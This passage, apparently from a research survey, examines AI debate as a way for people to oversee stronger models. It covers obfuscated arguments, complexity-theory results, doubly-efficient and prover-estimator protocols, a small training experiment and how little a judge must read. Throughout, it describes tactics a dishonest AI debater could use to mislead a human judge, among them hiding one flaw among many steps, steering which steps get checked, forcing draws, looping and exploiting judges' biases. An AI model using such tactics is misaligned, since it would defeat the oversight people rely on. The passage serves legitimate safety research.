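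This rule resolves accusations of obfuscation by giving up on delicate arguments, including correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept a similar loss in their prover-estimator protocol, which cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both depend on many exact details.

Another possible sign of an obfuscated argument is that it does not follow the reasoning that led the debater to its view, but an honest argument may not follow that reasoning either. Experts often reach an answer quickly through concepts and instincts built up over years, but they have to give a layperson a much longer argument without those shortcuts. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson able to check every step.

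The honest debater may simply find the other side's argument suspicious. Barnes told Filan (2021) that in a debate about mechanics she might notice that someone was using forces where an argument about energy would normally be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which approaches were reasonable. A judge has the same problem with most subjects worth debating.

One reader proposed that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. The reply on the post was that this is the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. If an expert says that an approach usually makes problems messy, and the opponent says that in its experience it does not, neither can prove its claim without going through every problem it has seen.

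Barnes hoped that a method called imitative generalisation might fill this gap. Researchers would search once for a set of written rules that people found plausible and that also fitted the training data. Debaters could then cite those rules instead of arguing about such experience anew in each debate. She told Filan that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work in practice.

More optimistically, obfuscation may be possible only in certain recognisable circumstances. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a reader pointed out that the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many claims. This is easy with prime factors, but elsewhere the debater might struggle to do it without soon contradicting itself.

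A reply in the same discussion said that weaker forms of obfuscation are common. For instance, a debater searching for the best example of something may offer the best it has found while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. The opponent can usually win by searching longer, so the judge could check whether the answer depends on which side gets more resources. This check fails for factoring, because a search reveals nothing useful until it finds a factor. To rule out obfuscation, researchers would have to show that such all-or-nothing searches occur only in problems with some other feature that a debate protocol could exploit, and the reply did not prove this.

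### How strong the evidence is

Later papers describe the finding more confidently than Barnes did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human debates and may be a likely result of debate in some settings. Buhl and colleagues call it the main way debate could fail to reach the verdict that a full examination of the argument would give. Both papers rely on the 2020 post. But Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that people could obfuscate in this way. They had written several arguments, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could produce them reliably. She was pessimistic herself, but did not think this should necessarily convince anyone else.

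The most useful missing test is to give the arguments to physicists who did not help write them and see whether they can find the errors. A reader asked whether the team had done this, and the answer was "not systematically". If independent experts found the errors quickly, the arguments would show only that the original debaters had missed them.

The same reader wondered whether the problem was limited to physics. Physics may suit the tactic unusually well, because an expert can use a conservation law to see that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of a long calculation about forces went wrong. But programmers can often run part of a program and see whether it behaves as claimed. In the debate about the online shop, debater B could test the nightly import separately from the web form, and each test would narrow the search for the flaw.

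Human experiments could also underestimate the danger because, according to the reply about independent experts, people may be naturally bad at a strategy that a trained model could master. The case for taking obfuscation seriously therefore depends more on the logical construction, which certainly works, than on the physics debates. Those debates make it plausible that something similar can happen in ordinary language, but they do not show how often it does.

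The same problem arises in iterated amplification, a related method in which a model answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and combining the answers. If the model cannot answer some of the easier questions, the result may be wrong, and an overseer may not be able to tell without examining the whole tree of questions and answers.

### Letting the judge leave a debate undecided

One response, from the research agenda in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, is to let a debate go undecided if neither side gives the judge a complete and convincing argument. The judge also reads the whole exchange instead of following one branch to a single claim. An obfuscated argument would then fail because the judge could not verify it, even if the opponent never found the flaw.

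Sam Bowman, one of the researchers behind the agenda, explained the aim in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. A judge might think one debater had argued much better and still answer 50-50, because that debater had not fully proved its case. Bowman was content for many debates to end this way, as long as the judge was right whenever a debate produced an answer.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a version of this rule with human debaters and judges. The judge gave a probability for each answer and chose when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who ended at 50% lost one point, while a judge who was 90% sure of the wrong answer lost 3.3, so a judge who was unsure did better to admit it.

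Even so, Bowman reported that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. The questions were about short stories that both debaters could read in full, so the study did not test whether judges would withhold a verdict on an argument too large for anyone to check. Nor did the experiments in the Anthropic update, because they left out the undecided option for simplicity.

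A dishonest debater can benefit from obfuscation even if the debate ends undecided. Michael and colleagues score each debater by the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to its answer, so a dishonest debater who would have ended with 10% gains 2.3 points by confusing the judge into answering 50-50. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about it winning, because a method that constantly produced draws would be unusable.

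The honest side can avoid the draw if it has an argument short enough for the judge to check completely. Otherwise, the undecided option makes the honest side's task harder too, as a reply on the Anthropic post concedes. The reply suggests that the option may be unnecessary where only average performance matters and an occasional wrong verdict does little harm.

Bowman acknowledged that the approach fails on questions where even the simplest correct argument is too complex for any human judge. The original debate proposal was meant to handle those questions.

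## What complexity theory proves about obfuscation and its remedies

The hope that debate can settle questions whose arguments are too long for any judge to follow comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time and asked which problems it could decide with the help of two debaters. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Theorists use this as a rough standard for what a computer can feasibly do.

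### Debaters with unlimited power

Without debaters, the judge can decide the problems in P, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve. If one AI can give the judge a solution to check, the judge can decide the problems in NP, such as large sudoku grids, which are hard to fill in but easy to check. Letting a second AI reply extends the range of problems the judge can decide, and so does each further statement. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

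The proof is short because theorists already knew how to rewrite every PSPACE problem as a game. One player wants a final check to return "yes" and the other wants "no". The answer to the problem is "yes" exactly when the first player can force a win. A debate is a game of this kind. For example, an amateur cannot tell whether black wins from a given Go position, but if two perfect players finish the game, the amateur only has to count the score.

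Perfect play assumes unlimited computing power, and a debater with that power can find any flaw, so the problem of obfuscation never arises. In the debate about the factors of RSA-2048, an unlimited opponent would factor the number and point to the half of the range where a factor lies. Irving and colleagues called their theorem an analogy and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend the theorem to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions, but their result also requires unlimited debaters.

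### What limited debaters can prove

Barnes and Christiano knew that real debaters would have limits, but they hoped that a model could use its own concepts to shorten arguments that would be impossibly long in human terms, and that the debaters would explain only the disputed parts to the judge. They came to think this was too optimistic because of obfuscated arguments. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

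MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a wizard, gives King Arthur a written proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random choices. If the claim is true, some proof must convince Arthur more than two-thirds of the time. If it is false, every proof must convince him less than a third of the time. Because Merlin has to write out the whole proof, limiting trust to MA means the judge can rely only on arguments that a debater could write out in full. Debate then loses its promised ability to settle a huge argument by following one path through it.

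A reader of the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works, and is close to how people would probably run debate in practice, but can only settle problems in the complexity class MA. Barnes and Christiano admitted that this objection might seem academic, but they thought it mattered because many important decisions rest on arguments that are too long to write out and too fragile to survive a few mistakes.

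### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol for arguments that debaters can write out. The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions, in ordinary language, are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics.

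1. Debater A carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Where a step calls for human judgement, such as whether a flaw is clear, A predicts what a person would say.
2. Debater B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person at most one question.
4. If the step is right, A wins. If it is wrong, B wins.

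B can find the mistake by carrying out the same instructions, comparing the two records line by line and pointing to the first difference. For a record of T steps, this takes time proportional to about T log T, only slightly more than doing the task once. Unlimited computing power does not help a dishonest A, because B can check each line with the abilities it already has. People must answer the same number of questions however long the record is.

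People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version that uses probabilities. A might predict that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study. If B disputes this, the judge asks many raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

This version works well only if small errors in those predictions do not add up. If every prediction is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K points, where K measures how much errors can add up. The number of human ratings then grows with K squared and not with the length of the record. Even for K = 1, though, the constants in the published protocol still call for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Those constants suit the proof, and a practical version would need much smaller ones.

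### Why human judgement has to be a black box

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, even if the verifier does not trust the prover. This seems to make the second debater unnecessary. The method turns the problem into equations, which the verifier tests at random numbers, most of which have no meaning in the original problem. A cheating prover will almost certainly fail these tests.

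The verifier can do this only if it has a complete formula for the problem, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. A researcher can ask a person whether a study has a clear flaw, but cannot ask what value that question takes when "yes" equals 7. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as a black box, or oracle: they can get answers from it but cannot see how it works. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same black box.

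The PSPACE theorem for debate relativises, but Shamir's theorem, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, does not. A game whose final check includes a question to a person is still a game, and the player with a winning strategy still wins. Debate relies on the opponent to catch false claims, whereas Shamir's proof uses algebra for this.

The black box is still an idealized model of people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters can predict human answers accurately, and treat those answers as correct. They leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

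### The price in length

For the online shop, doubly-efficient debate would require debater A to document how and why every part of the forty changed files works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Debater B's and the judge's tasks would still be easy, but the documentation might be many times longer than the code.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the difference in length could be enormous. A model may have learned quick ways to answer questions that a person could answer only through many small steps. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps. With recursion, A would write only its own 1,000 steps and then the 1,000 that justify the one B disputes, for a total of 2,000.

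Recursion avoids this work but makes obfuscation possible again. Some of the first 1,000 steps may be questions that neither debater can answer. A can fill them in with guesses, one of which is wrong, and B cannot find the wrong one without expanding all 1,000 steps.

The essay considers a countermeasure in which B invents a similar question whose answer it secretly knows. In the factoring debate, B would multiply two primes it chose and ask a fresh copy of A about the product's factors. If the copy cannot answer, A probably had no basis for its claims about the original number either.

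This fails for some problems. In proof-of-work puzzles, for example, the solver must find an input that makes a scrambling function produce a particular kind of output, and making up a typical puzzle along with its answer can be as hard as solving one. A reader also pointed out that the copy could just say "I don't know". To count this against A, the judge would need to know that the two questions were equally hard, and according to the reply, nobody could yet state that condition in a useful form.

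### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, July 2026 version) removes the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely claims are to be true.

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
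2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims whose answers together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. It can therefore express a belief such as "exactly one of these is false, but I don't know which".
4. A random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and a fixed rule works out whether the claim would be true in that case. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
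5. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine next. The estimator's probability for that subclaim carries over, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the judge decides it. The prover gains or loses by the same rule, with the judge's ruling in place of the random draw.

Suppose the estimator assigns a claim a 90% probability and the prover says this is too low. The prover gains 0.1 (1 minus 0.9) times the stake for that round if the claim is true, and loses 0.9 times the stake if it is false. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round and are highest for the judge's ruling. The prover also receives a small opening reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with its answer.

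Before the judge rules, a fresh copy of the prover supplies the evidence without seeing the debate. As in cross-examination, this stops the prover from changing its evidence to suit the course of the debate.

### How the estimator wins without finding the flaw

A prover might defend a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. If only one is false and neither side knows which, the opponent in ordinary recursive debate would have to pick one and would be wrong nine times out of ten.

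Here the estimator can say that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination in the random draw then has one false subclaim, so the draw is always consistent with the estimator's first answer and the prover gains nothing. Each subclaim has a 90% probability of being true, and the prover has to choose one and say how that figure is wrong.

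If the prover picks at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover can average more than zero only by knowing more about the subclaims than the estimator does. If nobody can find the flaw, the prover's answer earns no reward, and training will not reinforce it.

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. The prover could then choose the false subclaim, say that the estimator's probability of 90% is too high, and gain 0.9 by exposing its own mistake. Irving replied that the theory assumes both sides can use the same problem-solving methods, as they can if they are copies of one model. He thought that letting the estimator see the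 prover's reasoning would help ensure this, but that a much stronger or very different prover could still exploit the estimator.

### Stable and unstable arguments

An honest prover also needs protection, because a dishonest estimator can give those same ten 90% figures when all ten subclaims are true. Whether this helps the estimator depends on how the subclaims affect the main claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number called ρ (rho). Suppose each subclaim, taken by itself, has at most a small chance p of being answered wrongly. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance of a wrong answer to the main claim is then at most ρ times p, even if the errors fall in the most damaging pattern, so a lower ρ is better.

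The table compares two arguments, each with ten true subclaims. The first argument's main claim needs all ten to be true, while the second's needs any six. The bottom two rows show the payoff the prover receives from the estimator if the debate splits the claim once, the judge then rules on one subclaim, and the researchers have set the stakes for ρ = 2.

| | All ten must be true | Any six are enough |
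|---|---|---|
| Errors needed to change the conclusion | 1 | 5 |
| Worst chance of a wrong conclusion if each subclaim has a 1% chance of error | 10% | 2% |
| Value of ρ | 10 | 2 |
| Estimator's average error per subclaim if it says the main claim is certainly false and stays consistent | 10 percentage points | 50 percentage points |
| What an honest estimator pays | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| What the lying estimator pays | 0.10 | 0.50 |

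In the argument that needs all ten subclaims, the estimator can split one big lie into ten small ones. The honest prover then exposes an error of only 10 percentage points, so the estimator receives a smaller penalty for lying than for telling the truth. In the argument that needs only six, a consistent estimator must claim that at least five subclaims are false. The prover can always find one where the estimator is off by at least 50 points, so the estimator receives a smaller penalty for honesty.

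Setting the stakes for ρ = 10 would make the lie unprofitable in both arguments, but it would cut the opening reward from 0.25 to 0.01. Each further split shrinks the reward for honesty, which is 1 divided by ρ once for every round and once more at the start. After five splits, it is 1/64 of the final stake if ρ is 2 and a millionth if ρ is 10. A useful training signal would then require on the order of 32 and 100,000 debates respectively, which is no better than choosing subclaims at random.

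The claim about the online shop is fragile because the code change is safe only if all its parts are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a coding prover supply many reliable tests, so that the case for the code still holds if any one of them is in doubt. Their main example is whether most studies support a drug. If two-thirds do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4.

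### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side.

- **Completeness:** if the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn at least the full opening reward on average. This holds against any estimator, however powerful.
- **Soundness:** against any prover, some estimator of limited size can hold the prover's average reward to the opening reward multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

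A prover that is right 80% of the time can therefore earn only a little more than 80% of an always-honest prover's reward. If the conditions hold for almost all questions and training reaches the equilibrium in the theorem, the prover answers almost all questions correctly. In that equilibrium, the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator finds the best response to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The guarantee concerns average rewards, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

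The soundness proof begins with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever a test built from the prover's own abilities can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them, and it shows that only a limited number of adjustments are needed. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because every adjustment requires knowing the truth. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it.

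The size of that estimator is also a concern because the proof's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. Going from three subclaims to ten makes the bound about seven million times larger, yet an argument usually needs more subclaims to tolerate errors in some of them. A smaller estimator might work in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the chance that each subclaim is true on its own, as in the table above. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors. Descriptions written in 2025 use the old definition.

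### How much of the original problem remains

Barnes admired the 2025 work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions into smaller ones. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she said she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A protocol can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is accepting honest arguments that look the same, and she did not think the new protocol did this for the examples from 2020. She also found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation*, a bit misleading. The July 2026 version keeps the title, although its abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate".

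Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, expected the result to change the minds of most people who knew about obfuscation, because they had not realised that obfuscation needed to threaten only completeness. This matters for training because, although a protocol that rejects some true arguments is less useful, one that rewards obfuscated arguments teaches a model to produce them. If its assumptions hold, prover-estimator debate avoids rewarding obfuscated arguments but leaves Barnes's problem largely unsolved.

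How serious that problem is depends on how often honest debaters can find a stable argument. When asked for an example where this would be hard, Barnes named any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She acknowledged that the honest side in her own human debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that, under the old definition, a stable version of an argument is always possible if there is enough independent evidence for its simplest claims. But they were unsure whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces were independent. Ten tests of the online shop would not be independent if one programmer wrote them all and misunderstood how the nightly import worked. Irving added that the prover must also know the answers to its subclaims. Otherwise, it could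 use algebra to generate any amount of independent evidence that neither side could evaluate.

Pfau proposed measuring how often stable arguments exist by having models debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The judge would not see the textbook's proof, so the debaters, who would, would have to argue about which proof was more natural. He admitted it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that setting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for less exact ones.

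### Doing without the opponent

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability and a reason for one of them to be truthful. It returns to a single prover but still treats human judgement as a black box. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such method can work for every problem. If a conclusion depends on a million human answers and one wrong answer would change it, the judge has to check them all.

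Chen and colleagues therefore limit their main results to robust computations, whose conclusion stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The prover lists every question it would put to a person, along with the answer, and commits to the list by sending the judge a short code computed from it. The judge then asks people some of the questions. The prover must also show that it worked out those questions correctly, because later ones may depend on earlier answers. In the most efficient version, if errors in 1% of the answers wouldn't change the conclusion, the judge needs on the order of 100 checks, however long the list is. That version is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time.

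This removes the risk that the opponent is too weak or unwilling to help the judge. Like prover-estimator debate, however, it does not cover arguments that a single mistake would overturn. It also requires an exact description of the computation, which a free-form argument about a code change does not provide. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. That would reduce careless mistakes, but not misconceptions that most people share.

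### A first training test

Experiments must determine whether training can find the strategies in the prover-estimator theorem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters, for the two roles. They trained them on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

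Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each question in a batch. The estimator was trained at every iteration and the prover at every fifth, so the prover received at most 20 updates. Neither clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, and the largest took four days to run 120 iterations.

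In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou's results mostly show an absence of learning, because the prover barely changed, although their abstract describes agents that settle into "degenerate strategies" and exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The results are also poor evidence for their argument that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because the models could not write relevant subclaims.

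The experiment does not test the theorem directly. The theorem assumes that the prover can answer its own subclaims and split a claim in a stable way, and these models could do neither reliably. The rewards also differed. In the protocol, the estimator loses what the prover gains, and only the last subclaim goes to the judge. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator to match the stronger models' verdicts on individual subclaims. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation.

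The study does show that a lot has to work before the theorem becomes relevant. Guan and Hou recommend starting with claims that a program can check, training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and testing obfuscation only once learning is stable.

### What a safety case would still need

Even a protocol that fully solved obfuscation would be only one part of an argument that a model is safe. Buhl and colleagues argue that for debate's rewards to favour the behaviour developers want, it also needs good human input and assurance that the model explores good strategies during training. To conclude that the model will behave that way, they also require training to continue while the model is in use. Even then, they limit the conclusion to low-stakes settings, where developers can correct mistakes before the harm adds up.

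Human input may be the hardest of these to guarantee. Charlie Steiner, another reader of the 2025 post, asked what would happen if people consistently rated gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them so that people contradicted themselves. The estimator would then lose either by disagreeing with the judge or by being inconsistent.

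Irving agreed that this was a big issue. Debate is a quick way to reach the verdict people would reach if they examined the whole argument, and if people are consistently biased, that verdict can be wrong even when no debater cheats. He hoped that some protocols could withstand certain kinds of bias. He was especially worried about using such methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

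## Steering what the judge checks and learns

Even an unbiased judge can reach the wrong verdict by checking the wrong part of an argument. AI debate saves time because the judge reads only a small part of the case, so whoever picks that part can strongly influence the result. In the debate about the online shop, debater B sent the judge to sixteen lines of the nightly import. If debater A had picked the lines, the judge could have spent the same ten minutes on ones with nothing wrong in them.

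### Who picks the steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and one wrong step makes its conclusion false. The judge has time to check 20 steps and will recognise the mistake if they see it. The table shows the chance that the judge finds it.

| Who picks the 20 steps | If both debaters know where the flaw is | If neither debater knows |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, at random | 2% | 2% |
| The judge, by a rule that the debaters know in advance | 0% | 2% |
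| The honest opponent | 100%, on the first check | 2% |
| The dishonest debater | 0% | 2% |

The right-hand column assumes that the flaw is equally likely to be in any step, so it makes no difference who picks the steps to check. With an opponent that has partial knowledge, the result falls between the two columns. If the opponent can narrow the flaw down to 100 steps, the judge finds the flaw 20% of the time with 20 checks.

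If the judge chooses which steps to check by a predictable rule, such as every fiftieth step, a dishonest debater can write the flaw into a step the judge will skip. Random checks prevent this only if the debater has to finish the argument before learning which steps the judge has picked. This is why Chen and colleagues make their single prover commit to its answers first.

Random choices are even weaker in recursive debate, because each one discards part of the argument. Barnes and colleagues describe two debaters who can count exactly in a small range but only estimate in a large one. The dishonest debater overstates the total and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves of the range. The honest debater cannot tell which half is worse, so it picks one at random and loses the chance to catch about half of the excess. If the total was 64 too high, an excess of about one remains after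 six such choices. After ten, the range the debaters finally count has only about a one in sixteen chance of containing a mistake.

### Choosing pixels for a judge

Irving and colleagues compared random evidence with evidence chosen by debaters, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six bright pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, three each. One debater's goal was to have the judge name the right digit, and the other's was to have it name any wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 74.4%, even though the dishonest debater chose half of the pixels. With four pixels instead of six, accuracy rose from 48.2% with random pixels to 59.7% with debate.

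The order of play mattered too. With six pixels, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it revealed the last pixel and 67.4% when the liar did.

In another version, the liar had to name its false digit at the start and stick to it. The honest side then won 88.9% of the six-pixel debates. Part of this improvement came from the judge comparing only two digits instead of ten, but the liar also could no longer change its story to fit the pixels already revealed.

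The debaters could not misreport a pixel, so the liar had to mislead the judge with true evidence. It did best at passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. This rule meant an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Restricting what debaters can show may therefore protect some lies more than others.

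These debaters planned each move by trying out thousands of continuations on the judge itself, so they knew how it would react. The results show how well honest and dishonest selection can work when debaters know a simple judge almost perfectly, which is better than any debater can know a person.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies a more general model, in which debaters can state only basic facts. Debate favours the truth if there is time to state every relevant fact. For some types of question, it comes close to favouring the truth well before that point. On other questions, a debater can gain by stalling, confusing the judge or exploiting the judge's biases.

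### How little a judge needs to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. They measure this by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) the judge must read from the question and the debate combined. The debate can be as long as necessary, but the honest debater must be able to secure the right verdict whatever its opponent does.

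Their main method applies the single-step check of doubly-efficient debate to a circuit, which is a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose Alice says the circuit's final output is 0 and Bob says it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own record ends in a 1, he can point to that instead.
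3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named, then the output and the two inputs that Alice recorded for it.
4. Bob wins if he has found a mistake or a final output of 1. Otherwise, Alice wins.

If Alice records the wrong final output, there must be an earliest gate where her record goes wrong. That gate's inputs are recorded correctly, so the judge can see the mistake from three bits, the gate's two inputs and its output. If Alice's record is correct, any gate Bob sends the judge to will be correct too, and he loses. Bob can therefore choose which gate the judge checks without the judge having to trust him.

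To check one gate in a circuit of n gates, the judge needs at most log₂(n) + 3 bits. For 1,024 gates, that is 13 bits, ten to read the gate's number and three to check the gate. Checking 20 random gates in that circuit would take about 60 bits and find a single wrong gate only 2% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a recursive version. The debaters start at the final gate and work backwards, taking turns to choose which input to follow, until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge reads every choice and then that bit. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, the judge reads about 1,001 bits, compared with 23 in the first method, but Alice does not have to write down a million values.

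### From circuits to whole debates

The same method can shorten the judge's work in any other debate that a polynomial-time judge could decide by reading all of it. Alice writes out the calculation that this judge would perform, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and a new judge checks only that step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge can decide a problem by reading O(log n) bits exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. Here n is the length of the question in bits, and O(log n) means that the number of bits read grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log n, so squaring the question's length only doubles this limit. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that depends only on n.

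If every bit of an n-bit question can affect the answer, the judge has to read at least log n bits. For example, a judge who reads 20 bits, deciding after each one where to look next, can reach only about a million different places. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, but that is the minimum. The upper limit depends on the length of the original judge's calculation. If that takes n² gates, the limit is still only 43 bits.

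Finding the exact number of bits for a particular problem could be very difficult. A proof that some problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 bits would show that the problem also needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for such a problem is about 5n gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge saves little effort by choosing at random what to read. If all n bits of the question matter, a randomised judge who is right at least two-thirds of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits. For a million-bit question, this lowers the minimum from 20 bits to 17.

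The proof uses two questions that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. Each debater argues as it honestly would on the question where its side is right. The same debate could have happened on either question, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading the bit that differs. A judge who reads too few bits will usually miss it.

They also show how to replace a randomised judge with one that follows a fixed rule. If the randomised judge reads q bits, the replacement needs fewer than q + log(2k + n) + 10 bits, where k is the number of rounds. A fixed rule is safe here, unlike in the table above, because the judge following it looks where the opponent points.

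### When the opponent cannot find the flaw

These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. For a circuit of 1,024 gates, the assumption hardly matters because Bob can recalculate every gate. But the theorem about PSPACE/poly covers debates that may require moves no real AI system could find.

The assumption also matters when the steps are claims that Bob cannot evaluate. He can still use ten bits to identify a step, but he is guessing which one is wrong. If one of the 1,024 steps is wrong, the judge will usually read 13 bits, find no error and rule for Alice. The small number of queries therefore gives no protection against an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power.

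Alice also cannot write out the calculation of a black-box judge, such as a person or a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as another open problem, along with whether debates between real language models would need as few queries as the theory predicts.

Li and colleagues calculate how much work checking takes when the opponent does not know which subclaims are false. The opponent uses the structure of the argument to decide where to look. Suppose a debater says that two-thirds of the studies support a drug, when most do not. At least a quarter of the studies counted as supportive must then be miscounted, so an opponent who checks one of those at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a false subclaim. Picking from all the studies could lower the chance to about 17%.

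For more complicated arguments, the opponent sets the probability of picking each subclaim so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has at least a 1/ρ chance of including the subclaim it picks. Here ρ is the measure of an argument's fragility used in prover-estimator debate.

The chances of catching a lie multiply across levels of recursion, so with three levels and ρ = 4 at each, a single debate catches a lie at least one time in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would catch it 95% of the time. By comparison, if every claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 of them.

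Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better if the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask for it. Suppose every step in a three-level argument has a ρ of at least 4 and the simplest claims all involve different questions. The judge then needs at least 58 human answers to be right 95% of the time, even with help from an honest opponent who can see the whole argument. If the opponent already knew which of the simplest claims was false, the judge would need only one answer.

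### Looping and recursion payments

A dishonest debater can also keep the judge from reaching the flaw in its argument. Barnes and Christiano considered picking a debater at random to choose what to discuss next. They found that this allowed looping, in which the dishonest debater returns to the same question every time it gets to choose. The debate might then never reach a claim that the judge can decide.

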